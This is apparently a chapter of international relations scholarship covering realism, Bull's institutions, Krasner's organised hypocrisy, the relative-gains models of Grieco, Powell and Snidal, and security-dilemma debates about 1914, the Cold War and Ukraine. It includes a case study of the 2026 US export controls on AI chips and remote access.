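Competition explains general staffs well, because an army without one was likely to lose to an army that had one, but it explains the treatment of diplomats much less well. A government gains no military advantage by leaving a hostile embassy alone, and might learn useful secrets by raiding it. In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, with Ayatollah Khomeini's approval, and held 52 Americans until January 1981. The United States could have imprisoned Iranian diplomats in Washington but expelled them instead,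 perhaps partly for the hostages' sake. The UN Security Council unanimously called for the Americans' release. Even the Soviet Union voted for this, though it had good reason to welcome the collapse of American influence in Iran. When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, Iran found very little sympathy abroad.

Waltz could say that Iran suffered for ignoring accepted practice, as his theory predicts. But imprisoning diplomats harms a state only if other governments object, whereas a state without a general staff loses battles whatever others think of it. In Iran's case, the competitive pressure comes from governments that accept the rule protecting diplomats, even if each accepts it mainly to protect its own. Wendt goes further in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), arguing that anarchy alone does not produce self-help, because states may come to treat one another as enemies,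 rivals or friends.

### What institutions add

Mearsheimer concludes that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". He points out that no organisation makes states obey the rules they made, so they must choose to follow them. NATO helped prevent a third world war, but he regards it as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat and thinks the balance of power was the main reason war was avoided. He accepts that states cooperate, and one of his examples is German and Soviet cooperation against Poland in 1939.

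Collective security promises weak states more than any other institutional theory. It requires states to give up changing borders or governments by force, to join automatically against any aggressor even when their own interests are not at stake, and to trust one another to do both. Mearsheimer thinks this is too much trust to expect of states that could be ruined by a mistake. The League of Nations' response to Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 supports his view. The League imposed sanctions but left out oil, Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships, and Italy annexed Ethiopia the next year.

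In reply, Keohane and Martin (1995) asked why major states would spend resources expanding institutions that do not matter. Mearsheimer's explanation is that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer a more hopeful theory. Ruggie (1995) objected that after 1945 American leaders had institutional aims as well as power in mind when they dealt with the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and that realists opposed them for those aims each time.

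Mearsheimer's explanation is awkward for him because it gives ideology a large influence over the strongest state in the world. Still, a government may invest in an institution for the same reason it invests in a navy, in which case the institution is an instrument of power, as he says. But such an institution still has effects. Through NATO, Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people, has allied troops on its soil and a place in common defence plans, which it would probably have found hard to get by bargaining with Washington alone.

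Much of this debate also fails to address Bull's argument. Mearsheimer defines institutions as negotiated rules, usually written into agreements and housed in organisations with staff and budgets. Bull's institutions, such as diplomacy and the balance of power, were not negotiated. Buzan, in *The primary institutions of international society*, contrasts scholars who study how self-interested states bargain over particular matters, such as fishing or arms control, with Bull's school, which studies common interests and shared values across the whole society of states. So the failure of the League does not show that states have no common rules in Bull's sense. However, Bull's idea of an institution is so broad that it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. If war and the balance of power are both institutions of international society, most of what realists describe could happen inside that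 society.

### Sovereignty as organised hypocrisy

Krasner argues that states have always professed respect for sovereignty, the rule on which Bull's argument most depends, and have always broken it. He calls this organised hypocrisy. The Peace of Westphalia of 1648, from which many textbooks date the sovereign state, set rules for how German princes treated their religious minorities. Catholics in Lutheran states and Lutherans in Catholic ones could worship at home, and France and Sweden guaranteed the terms. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia declared that they might use arms against countries whose revolutions threatened others, and Austria then crushed a new constitutional government in Naples. Krasner finds a breach of this kind in every major peace treaty from 1648 to the 1990s.

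Not all these breaches harmed the weaker side. Governments sign human rights conventions, accept loans with conditions attached or join the European Union because they expect to gain more than they give up. In other cases a strong state threatens a weak one or imposes its will, as the Soviet Union did when it set up communist governments in eastern Europe.

Peace treaties are an odd sample, because victors often write them when the losers can hardly refuse. Krasner used them partly to offset a weakness he admits in his other examples, which he chose because they were breaches. More important for weak states, he distinguishes two kinds of sovereignty. Autonomy means that no outsider has authority inside the country. Legal sovereignty means that other states recognise the country as able to make treaties in its own right. Strong states violate autonomy all the time, but Krasner accepts in *Sovereignty*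 (1999) that political leaders have usually honoured legal sovereignty.

Krasner (2013), in *Recognition: organized hypocrisy once again*, adds that recognised states in today's world have not been conquered. Recognition also makes it easier to sign contracts and obtain foreign aid, though a country can manage without it. Somaliland, which no state then recognised, had a foreign-supported HIV programme when the rest of Somalia had none. Krasner concludes that principles matter but do not decide the outcome, a view Bull could have shared. His evidence shows that weak states often become dependent, but it gives little reason to think that they often cease to exist.

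### The price of breaking a rule

A strong state may still suffer for breaking a rule. In August 1914 Germany invaded Belgium, whose neutrality Prussia and the other great powers had guaranteed in 1839. The German chancellor admitted to parliament that the invasion broke international law, and promised to make good the wrong later. Britain already had reasons to help France, but the invasion won over most of the ministers who had opposed war, so it probably brought Britain in sooner and more united. The treaty did not keep the German army out, but it helped Belgium gain a powerful ally, and Belgium was free again four years later.

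A rule may also lead a strong state to change its methods. In 1916 the United States occupied the Dominican Republic and ran it under an American military government for eight years. In 1965, during a Dominican civil war, it sent 23,000 troops within a week. Dominican officers had overthrown the elected president, Juan Bosch, two years earlier, and the American troops kept his supporters from bringing him back. Waltz mistakenly writes that the troops themselves toppled Bosch. This time the United States persuaded the Organization of American States to lend its name to the force, and several Latin American countries sent soldiers. Dominicans held an election in 1966, and the last foreign troops left within eighteen months of the landing. A few years later, as Waltz says, the United States undermined President Salvador Allende of Chile without open force.

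The gap in power between the United States and the Dominican Republic was no smaller in 1965 than in 1916, so something else must explain the change. The rule against intervention may have made it harder to govern another country openly. But American leaders were also competing with the Soviet Union for support in Latin America, and they may have found easier ways to get what they wanted. Covert action is slightly clearer evidence that the rule mattered, because a government that thought otherwise would have less reason to hide its breaches, although it may be hiding them from its own voters. None of this helped Bosch or Allende much, but it meant that Dominicans and Chileans kept their own states.

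### Cases that separate the two views

Realists and Bull both expect a strong state to leave a weak one alone when conquest would bring heavy losses or no benefit. Their predictions differ when the strong state could conquer the weak one easily, would gain by it, could not get the same benefit through indirect control, and has no reason to fear that a third state will fight to protect interests of its own. Realists should expect conquest in such cases, while Bull should expect restraint fairly often. If outsiders punish the conqueror, it matters whether they had anything at stake besides the rule against conquest.

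Few cases meet all these conditions. Even Lesotho, which South Africa surrounds and whose water it needs, is a doubtful case, because South Africa could control it so easily that it had no need to annex it. In January 1986 South Africa closed the border, and within three weeks Lesotho's army had overthrown the government. That October the new rulers signed a treaty to supply South Africa with water.

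The Gambia comes closer to showing that a rule can protect a weak state. It lies along a river, surrounded by Senegal except at the coast, and separates most of Senegal from a southern region where a separatist revolt began in 1982. Senegalese troops put down a coup in the Gambia in 1981, at its president's request, and stayed on. The two countries formed a confederation, but the Gambian government resisted closer union. In 1989 Senegal withdrew its soldiers, partly because it wanted them for a crisis with Mauritania, and let the confederation end. Its troops returned in 2017 to make a defeated president leave office, and again the Gambia stayed independent. African governments had agreed in 1964 to respect the borders they had at independence, and Senegal, which relied on foreign aid, would probably have faced some penalty for annexing its neighbour. It is hard to see which outside power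 would have penalised Senegal for any reason other than breaking that rule.

In 2002 the International Court of Justice awarded Cameroon the Bakassi peninsula, where Nigeria had troops and both countries hoped to find oil. Nigeria, with about eight times Cameroon's population, at first rejected the judgment, but in 2006 it agreed to give up the land it held, and it completed the handover in 2008. Britain, France, Germany and the United States witnessed the agreement, and Nigeria's president valued good relations with them, so a realist can point to pressure from stronger states. But apart from France, which was close to Cameroon, those states had no obvious stake in who owned the peninsula. The case counts against the view that rules never restrain the stronger side. However, Nigeria's survival did not depend on Bakassi, and Waltz and Mearsheimer would expect a rule to fail soonest when a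 strong state thinks its safety requires breaking it.

Unrecognised states offer another comparison. Taiwan has survived although few governments recognise it, probably more because of the sea and American weapons than because of any rule. Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region that was legally part of Azerbaijan, governed itself for about three decades without recognition from any UN member. Azerbaijan took it in a day in September 2023, and nearly all of its more than 100,000 people fled. Azerbaijan also wanted a route across southern Armenia, a recognised state with a much weaker army, but that autumn it kept negotiating for the route and did not seize it. Armenia's legal standing may explain this, but Iran had also warned that it would not accept any change to its border with Armenia. Azerbaijani troops already held some high ground inside Armenia, which they had seized in 2021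 and 2022, and Azerbaijan had suffered little for taking it.

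## When concern for relative gains prevents cooperation

A government may refuse a profitable agreement even if it trusts its partner to keep it. In *Theory of International Politics* (p. 105), Waltz says that insecure states ask "Who will gain more?" from a deal rather than whether both will gain. If the gains divide two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. A state's relative gain is what it gains compared with its partner or rival. Realists think that worry about relative gains prevents much cooperation that would make everybody richer.

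Many opponents of structural realism, including Robert Keohane, treated cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation and thought that repeated dealings could often overcome it. Better inspections would not remove the obstacle Waltz describes, because a partner that keeps its promises can still become a danger by gaining more from the agreement.

### Grieco's formula

Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, put the claim into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

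U = V − k(W − V)

*V* is a state's gain from a deal, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state minds a gap between the two gains. *U* is the value the state puts on the deal, and the state accepts the deal if *U* is above zero.

Suppose a railway between two countries would bring a gain of 20 to A and 10 to B. For B, *U* is 10 − 10*k*, so B agrees only if *k* is below 1. If *k* is 0.5, *U* is 5 and B agrees. If *k* is 2, *U* is −10 and B refuses, even though the railway would make it richer. In general, a state accepts the smaller share as long as the other state's gain, *W*, divided by its own, *V*, is less than 1 + 1/*k*. It therefore refuses once the split reaches three to one if its *k* is 0.5, or three to two if its *k* is 2.

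A could save the railway deal by paying B 4 out of its own share. The gains would then be 16 and 14, and B would agree at any *k* below 7. So an uneven split blocks a deal mainly when the two sides can't adjust it, for instance because A's voters would reject the payment, or because A's gain is military know-how and it can't transfer part of it to B.

Grieco expected *k* to vary between states and relationships. It would be low between long-standing allies with a common enemy, and higher for a state in decline or where the partner could easily turn its gains into weapons. This fits American policy after 1945 quite well. The United States helped western Europe and Japan recover, and their economies mostly grew faster than its own for two decades, but it was much more worried about the Soviet Union.

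Under the formula, the railway is worth 20 + 10*k* to A, so the more A cares about gaps in gains, the more it likes the deal. But Grieco describes states as defensive, anxious to stop others from pulling ahead but not especially keen to pull ahead themselves, so the formula fits Mearsheimer's great powers better than Grieco's states.

### The Tokyo Round codes

Grieco tested the idea on trade by studying how, from 1980 to 1987, the United States and the European Community carried out six codes on non-tariff barriers. The codes came from the Tokyo Round of world trade negotiations, held from 1973 to 1979, and covered customs valuation, import licences, anti-dumping duties, subsidies, product standards and government purchasing.

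If cheating were the only serious obstacle, all six codes should have done well, because the main parties were few, expected to trade with each other indefinitely, and met in committees where they could complain about breaches. According to Grieco, the codes on valuation, licences and dumping worked fairly well, but those on subsidies, standards and government purchasing did not. He attributes much of the difference to the Community's fear that American firms would gain more than European ones from stricter or broader rules.

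The finding is striking because most of these countries were military allies, so *k* should have been low. But it gives little support to Waltz's argument, because European governments did not expect an ally like the United States to use its export profits to attack them. They also had a simpler motive, since their state telephone companies and electricity utilities bought from national manufacturers. These manufacturers would have lost orders to American competitors and had the political influence to prevent it. A government protecting them would have resisted the same proposals without comparing national gains.

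Hard bargaining over shares is poor evidence that states care about relative gains. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that an arms or trade treaty always has many possible versions, so states have to agree on one before they can worry about enforcing it. A state would rather have 20 than 10 even if it didn't care what the other got. If the treaty will last for decades, a better share is worth holding out for, so a long future can delay an agreement even though it would make the agreement easier to enforce. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) goes further and argues that any division of a good is relative and that the contrast between absolute and relative gains "obscures more than it reveals". But the contrast is still useful, because wanting a larger share cannot explain why a government would give up its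 own profit to keep a rival from profiting.

### When force is cheap enough to use

Grieco's formula describes a state that cares about the gaps between its own gains and those of others, but does not explain why it should. Powell's (1991) *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* starts from states that care only about what they themselves end up with, and shows that they will sometimes act as if they cared about these gaps. Whether they do depends on how much they would lose by using force.

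In an invented example, B owns a province worth 100 that A wants, and A would have an even chance of taking it in a war. The railway would again bring A 20 and B 10. A could spend its larger gain on its army, which would raise its chance of winning to 65 per cent. Before subtracting the cost of the war, an attack would then be worth 65 to A on average instead of 50.

| Cost of war to A | Does A attack without the railway? | Does A attack with it? | Should B agree to the railway? |
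|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | No | No | Yes: B gains 10 |
| 55 | No | Yes | No: B gains 10 but can expect to lose 65 |
| 40 | Yes | Yes | No: B gains 10 but its expected loss rises by 15 |

B never compares itself with A, but someone who saw it refuse the railway when war would do little damage, and accept when war would do a lot, might conclude that its *k* had changed. Powell can therefore treat much of the quarrel between realists and their opponents as a disagreement about circumstances, since realists have in mind a world in which force is a practical option and their opponents do not.

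In the middle case A would be better off if it could bind itself not to attack, because it would then get the railway, but no authority would hold it to the promise. The result also depends on B having no protector and no good defence. If B could spend its 10 on fortifications that cancelled A's advantage, A's chance would stay at 50 per cent and the railway would be safe at a cost of 55. So relative gains, like the security dilemma, should matter less when the defence has the advantage.

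The problem Powell describes is worst between states that are fairly evenly matched, where a modest gain could change who would win a war. It matters less to a weak state facing a much stronger one. The United States could defeat Mexico with or without the profits of their trade, so Mexico gives up little safety by letting the United States gain more. Mexico may worry about becoming dependent on that trade, but that is a different danger.

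### More than two states

Most countries have more than one possible rival. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that when there are only two states, concern for relative gains can impede cooperation and even turn milder situations into a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier stag hunt, each country valued mutual restraint at 4 and arming alone at 3, which left the other with 1. Under Grieco's formula, mutual restraint is still worth 4 but arming alone is worth 3 + 2*k*, so once *k* is above 0.5 each country would rather be the only one armed.

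The effect weakens quickly with more states. Suppose B compares its gain with the average gain of all the other states, and the railway still gives 20 to A and 10 to B. If there is one bystander, C, which gains nothing, the others' average is 10. B gains the same amount, so it has no relative loss and agrees whatever its *k*. With two bystanders, the average falls to about 7. B still falls behind A, but it gains more than the average, so the more it cares about its relative position, the more it wants the railway.

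A state can risk more by staying out of a cooperative arrangement than by joining it. Britain declined to join the six countries that founded the European Economic Community in 1957, saw their economies grow faster than its own, and applied for membership in 1961.

The calculation assumes B worries about every other state equally, which few states do. South Korea watches North Korea more closely than it watches Portugal. If A counts for 90 per cent of B's worries, B agrees only when *k* is below 1.25, which is almost the two-state result. Snidal allows for this when a few states dominate, and concludes that relative gains may then affect who cooperates with whom. His argument is strongest for middling states with many partners and weakest for two leading rivals.

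### American controls on AI chips

The United States and China are close to being such a pair in artificial intelligence. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best chips for training and running AI models, and Chinese companies would gladly buy more. Both sides would profit, but the American government has restricted the trade since October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the controls have grown "in fits and starts" but the long-term trend is clear.

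One case that fits the argument is a relaxation of export controls. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a rule of January 2026 under which US officials stopped presuming that they would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began to judge each application separately. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that exporters had to meet an unusual condition by showing that the total computing power they sent would not exceed half of what went to customers in the United States. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, the sales also carried a 25 per cent tariff, which moved some of the gain to the American side, much as A's payment moved some of it to B.

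The cap on computing power exported to China rose whenever Americans bought more. This would have made little sense if Washington's only aim had been to keep dangerous amounts out of Chinese hands. Such a cap suits a government that wants to stay ahead, but it would also suit one that wanted to spare American customers a shortage. Baker McKenzie mentions that exporters had to certify that domestic supply was sufficient.

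Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so about 750 of them would reach the threshold. Leading laboratories train their models on many thousands of chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

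### Would refusing to sell make sense?

Suppose a batch of chips is worth 10 to the United States in profit and 15 to China in what it can do with them. By Grieco's formula, the United States should refuse to sell if its *k* is above 2, assuming China gets nothing without the sale. If Chinese-made chips would give China 3 anyway, refusing is worth −3*k* to the United States and selling is worth 10 − 5*k*, so it should sell unless *k* is above 5. If China could get 5 or more elsewhere, the United States should sell however much it cares about gaps. Nvidia has long made a similar argument, that controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei. The case for refusing therefore depends heavily on how good the substitutes are.

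Powell's argument applies less directly. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them would be extremely destructive and, on his reasoning, neither should mind much if the other gains more. But governments can use AI for purposes well short of war. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists cyber-espionage, disruption of computer networks and disinformation as uses of AI, along with better conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction. A state could use some of these even against a nuclear power without much harm to itself. And if AI ever helped one side to disarm the other, war would become less damaging for the stronger side.

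The rule exempts recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These systems make a lot of money for Chinese companies. A government that minded every Chinese gain equally would have restricted them too, while one that feared only gains with military uses would have exempted them. The bureau says it exempted them because they "do not pose the same national security threat". This fits Powell's argument better than a fixed *k*, although data centres that wanted to keep those customers also had an interest in the exemption.

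### Effects on Chinese laboratories

The rule is too recent to have had much effect, but it threatens to slow Chinese laboratories considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who say Moonshot AI expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months.

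The rule explains only part of Z.AI's delay. One of the newspaper's sources attributes some of it to American companies' measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have commercial reasons to stop competitors from copying them. On 23 November Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and said that it matched models about three or four times as large. If that is true in practice, Chinese laboratories can make up for some of the missing chips with better design. Still, Moonshot would probably not expect its schedule to double if a good substitute were available.

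### Other explanations of the policy

American politicians do talk about relative gains. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman, John Moolenaar, said that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". But domestic politics explains much of the timing. The week before, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal.

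The administration was also divided. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that the bureau described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The treasury secretary had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to act against Megaspeed. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that President Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China during a fragile trade truce.

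The scandal explains the rule's November timing better than the demand for it. According to Introl, the House had already voted 369 to 22 to control remote access months before Huang resigned. Both parties have supported controls since 2022, as a realist would expect when the two leading powers are rivals. The size and direction of each step are harder for realism to explain, because within eleven months the same administration made it easier to sell China some chips and harder to rent it others, while the two countries' relative power hardly changed. Chip sales, the trade truce and disputes between departments must account for much of that.

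China denies that American security is at stake. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", and Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The threat is credible, because China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 and American manufacturers quickly felt the effects. When a rival can retaliate like this, a state loses more by denying it gains. Tang reports that when the rule came out, senators were already proposing to go further, for instance by letting Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China.

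Some of the harm falls on countries outside the rivalry. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think the chips are more likely to be diverted from there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file reports. The bureau says in the rule that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting their exports to the United States. Malaysia had already promised not to let itself "be used to get around export controls". Neither Malaysia nor the United States has reason to fear what the other might do with its profits from a data centre, and from Snidal's argument we would expect them to cooperate easily. Malaysia may still lose business because its customers are Chinese.

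## Whether real arms races and wars were spirals

Richardson's equations and Jervis's games show that two governments can become enemies even if both would settle for what they have. To find out whether this has happened, historians need to know what each government would have accepted if it had felt safe, and governments seldom write that down.

### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. The year before, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, had named Britain as Germany's most dangerous enemy at sea. He wanted a fleet strong enough to make fighting Germany risky for Britain, so that Britain would give way in other disputes, though he did not expect to outbuild the Royal Navy. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, still hoped in February 1914 that the fleet would keep Britain out of a European war.

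Britain was therefore right to see the German fleet as a threat. The later stages of the naval race look more like a spiral. In 1909 British ministers feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its programme, and ordered eight battleships instead of the four they had planned. Germany turned out to have built more slowly than they expected. In 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to discuss limits, but the Germans wanted a promise of British neutrality in return, and Britain would not leave France to face Germany alone. Germany then put more of its money into its army.

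The Anglo-German naval race had slackened by 1914, and the war began over Serbia. The German fleet mattered mainly because it had helped to push Britain towards France and Russia.

### Faith in attack before 1914

The case for a spiral is stronger on land, where generals trusted in attack although their weapons favoured the defence. In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, Van Evera (1984) argued that this "cult of the offensive", which many politicians shared, was a principal cause of the war. The French general Ferdinand Foch tried to prove that better guns helped the attacker. He reasoned that if two thousand men attack one thousand, the attackers fire a thousand more bullets a minute than the defenders when everyone fires once a minute, and ten thousand more when everyone fires ten times. He ignored the fact that the defenders would be in a trench while the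 attackers crossed open ground.

Jack Snyder (not the Snyder who reviewed Mearsheimer's book) asked in *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) why soldiers believed in attack. Part of his answer was that attack suits armies as organisations. An attacking general can follow his own plan instead of reacting to the enemy's, and an offensive doctrine helps to justify a large professional force. Many French politicians wanted to rely more on reservists and short-service conscripts. Most officers thought such troops were fit only for defence, so those who wanted a professional army had a reason to insist on attack.

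When attack seems easy, small changes in strength seem decisive. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) gives an example in which a surprise move turns one side's two-to-one disadvantage into a two-to-one advantage. This can win the war if attackers need to be only one and a half times as strong as defenders, but it achieves little if they need to be three times as strong. Russia therefore had reason to mobilise early in July 1914, after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Germany planned to beat France before Russia was ready, so it could not wait once Russia had begun mobilising.

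Van Evera thinks Germany and Austria-Hungary instigated the crisis, partly because they expected to be weaker later, so he does not treat the First World War as an accident. He thinks belief in the advantage of attacking then made the crisis uncontrollable.

### Did German leaders want the war?

Lieber (2007) rejects much of this in *The New History of World War I*. He concludes from newly available evidence that German leaders provoked the war in order to dominate the continent, knew that it would almost certainly be long and bloody, and did not lose control of events at the end. If he is right, a false belief in easy victory did not lead them to war. The many quotations from generals praising attack do not prove that they expected a quick victory, because an officer who privately expects a long war may still promise his troops a short one.

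In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg argues that French and Russian leaders thought about preventive war much as the Germans did, and that Germany was reacting to Russian mobilisation. Dale Copeland answers that France and Russia mobilised only because they thought, correctly, that war was days away. He says Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia because it wanted to fight before Russia became too strong. Stephen Schuker adds that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile, but Jervis thinks their fears were not unreasonable.

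Copeland's reading shows that leaders can start a war deliberately and still act out of fear. Better communication would not have removed Germany's fear, because Russia could have calmed it only by remaining weak, which would have left Russia exposed to Germany. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (2016) warns that every consensus has been short-lived. For now, the evidence suggests that German leaders risked a great war more knowingly than the spiral model implies, and that alliances and mobilisation plans then helped to spread it.

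### Jervis on the Cold War

Jervis (2001), who had done much to explain the security dilemma, concluded in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the dilemma did not cause the Cold War. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls that when he asked Jervis whether he then believed the security dilemma existed at all, Jervis smiled and asked him questions in return.

Jervis reasons that if the security dilemma had caused the Cold War, the archives should show two governments that were mainly trying to keep what they had, regretted the rivalry and looked for ways to reduce it. Fear of exploitation would have been the main obstacle to a settlement, and much of the conflict would have ended if each government could have read the other's files.

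The Soviet record does not fit the spiral model. Jervis knows of no serious Soviet plan for an unprovoked attack on western Europe, but Soviet leaders still wanted to change the status quo. Stalin tried to expand Soviet influence in Iran, Turkey and Korea when he saw an opportunity. He also needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home, so little short of an American withdrawal from western Europe would have reassured him. His successors believed that the world was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along. When Kennedy objected at Vienna in 1961, Khrushchev replied that ideas could not be suppressed.

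American leaders would gladly have frozen the status quo but did not think they could. Local revolutions kept upsetting it whatever either superpower wanted, so Washington tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever it could. Jervis calls this a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides might give up expansion in return for safety but no available arrangement would make them safe. The idea is useful, but it stretches the concept of a security dilemma a long way, because reassurance, the usual remedy, no longer works.

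Whether a conflict counts as a spiral also depends on how far back one traces a government's motives. Recent research suggests that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to gain leverage over West Berlin. That looks offensive, but he probably wanted the leverage largely for reasons that seem defensive: to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany.

Jervis thinks the arms competition was closer to a true security dilemma, at least from the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union became able to retaliate after an American first strike. Leaders on both sides then kept building weapons because they feared inferiority, not to coerce the other. In Europe, the Soviet Union kept an army larger than it needed and organised for attack. The United States responded with more nuclear forces and more ways of using them, which threatened the Soviet Union in turn. So the Cold War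 included an arms spiral, although something else had started the conflict.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Mearsheimer's explanation of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine resembles a security dilemma. In 2008 NATO declared that Ukraine would one day become a member. NATO governments did not intend to attack Russia, but Mearsheimer argues that Russian leaders saw a hostile alliance approaching their border. After 2014 they also watched the United States arm and train Ukrainian troops. In his view, they invaded to stop Ukraine from becoming a Western stronghold.

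Other scholars explain the war by what Vladimir Putin wanted. In July 2021 he published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and that Ukraine could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia. In June 2022 he compared his task to that of Peter the Great, who he said had taken back Russian land. That September Russia declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian provinces, including areas its army did not hold, although it could have had a buffer against NATO without annexing anything.

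The timing of Russia's attacks also counts against Mearsheimer, though not decisively. Ukraine was legally non-aligned when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and it was not close to joining NATO in 2022. Mearsheimer can reply that by the time of the 2014 seizure protesters had just driven out a president friendly to Moscow, and that Western weapons could worry Russia even if Ukraine never joined. He also points out that Russia invaded with too few troops to occupy the whole country. But Russia sent some of them toward Kyiv, which suggests that Putin expected the government to fall quickly and did not think he would need more.

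The most useful evidence would show whether Putin would have accepted a neutral Ukraine that could defend itself. Reuters reported in September 2022 that his envoy, Dmitry Kozak, had obtained a provisional promise that Ukraine would stay out of NATO, and that Putin had rejected it as the war began. The Kremlin denied the report. In peace talks in spring 2022, Ukraine offered neutrality in return for guarantees from other states. Russia wanted a cap of 85,000 troops on the Ukrainian army and a veto over whether the guarantors came to Ukraine's aid.

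Ukrainian neutrality would have addressed a Russian fear of NATO bases. Russia's further demands would have left Ukraine unable to resist Russia. They make more sense if Russia wanted control, though a very frightened government might have made the same demands. Russian records from 2021 could settle the question. The evidence so far suggests that Putin's aims mattered more than fear of NATO, but NATO's 2008 declaration was still a mistake because it alarmed Russia without protecting Ukraine.

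### Measuring the offence-defence balance

Much of the theory depends on the offence-defence balance, but scholars do not agree on what it is. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, defines it as the difference between what a state can expect from attacking and from defending. Van Evera measures it by how likely a determined aggressor would be to conquer a state with similar resources, counting geography, alliances and the popularity of governments as well as weapons. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann measure it by how much an attacker would have to spend, compared with the defender, if both used their forces as well as possible. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, suggests that scholars stop looking for a single balance and accept that they have several theories.

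Whether attack had the advantage in a war can depend on which of these definitions we use. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, so attack had the advantage if we judge by results. Fearon points out that in the 1930s only Germany had learned to use tanks well. By the 1970s both NATO and the Warsaw Pact had mastered them, and many experts thought the defence was stronger in central Europe. The tank may therefore have made Germany more powerful in 1940 without favouring attackers in general.

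Many military technologies can be used for both attack and defence. Railways carried Prussian armies to the Austrian frontier in 1866, and in 1914 they let France move troops from its eastern border to stop the Germans on the Marne.

According to Van Evera, Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated the power of attack in the late 1930s, the opposite of the generals' mistake before 1914. Each was therefore less alarmed when Hitler threatened another country. Believing that defence is strong should calm a spiral, but in this case the belief helped an aggressor.

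### Van Evera's tests and the challenges to them

In his 1998 article, Van Evera tested whether war is more common when conquest is easy or when leaders think it is. His ratings for Europe are his own estimates, based on historians' work.

| Period | Military conditions favoured | Military and diplomatic conditions together favoured | Leaders thought these together favoured | War among great powers |
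|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defence | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1816–56 | Defence | Defence | Defence | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither clearly | Attack | Attack | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defence | Defence | Defence | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defence | Defence | Attack | High |
| 1919–45 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defence | Defence | Defence | Low |

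War follows leaders' beliefs closely in this table. But beliefs and reality differ only in 1890–1918, so Van Evera's claim that beliefs matter more than reality rests on a single period. That period also did much to inspire the theory, and Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, warn against using the same case to form a theory and to test it. Van Evera also rated the periods knowing when the wars had happened.

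Van Evera considers his two other tests weaker. In ancient China, wars became much more savage as mass infantry and better siege engines made conquest easier, but the evidence is too thin to rule out other causes. The United States, protected by oceans, fought other great powers three times in two centuries, while Britain, France, Russia and Germany averaged five such wars. The difference fits his theory, but democracy or the lack of a great power next door might also explain it.

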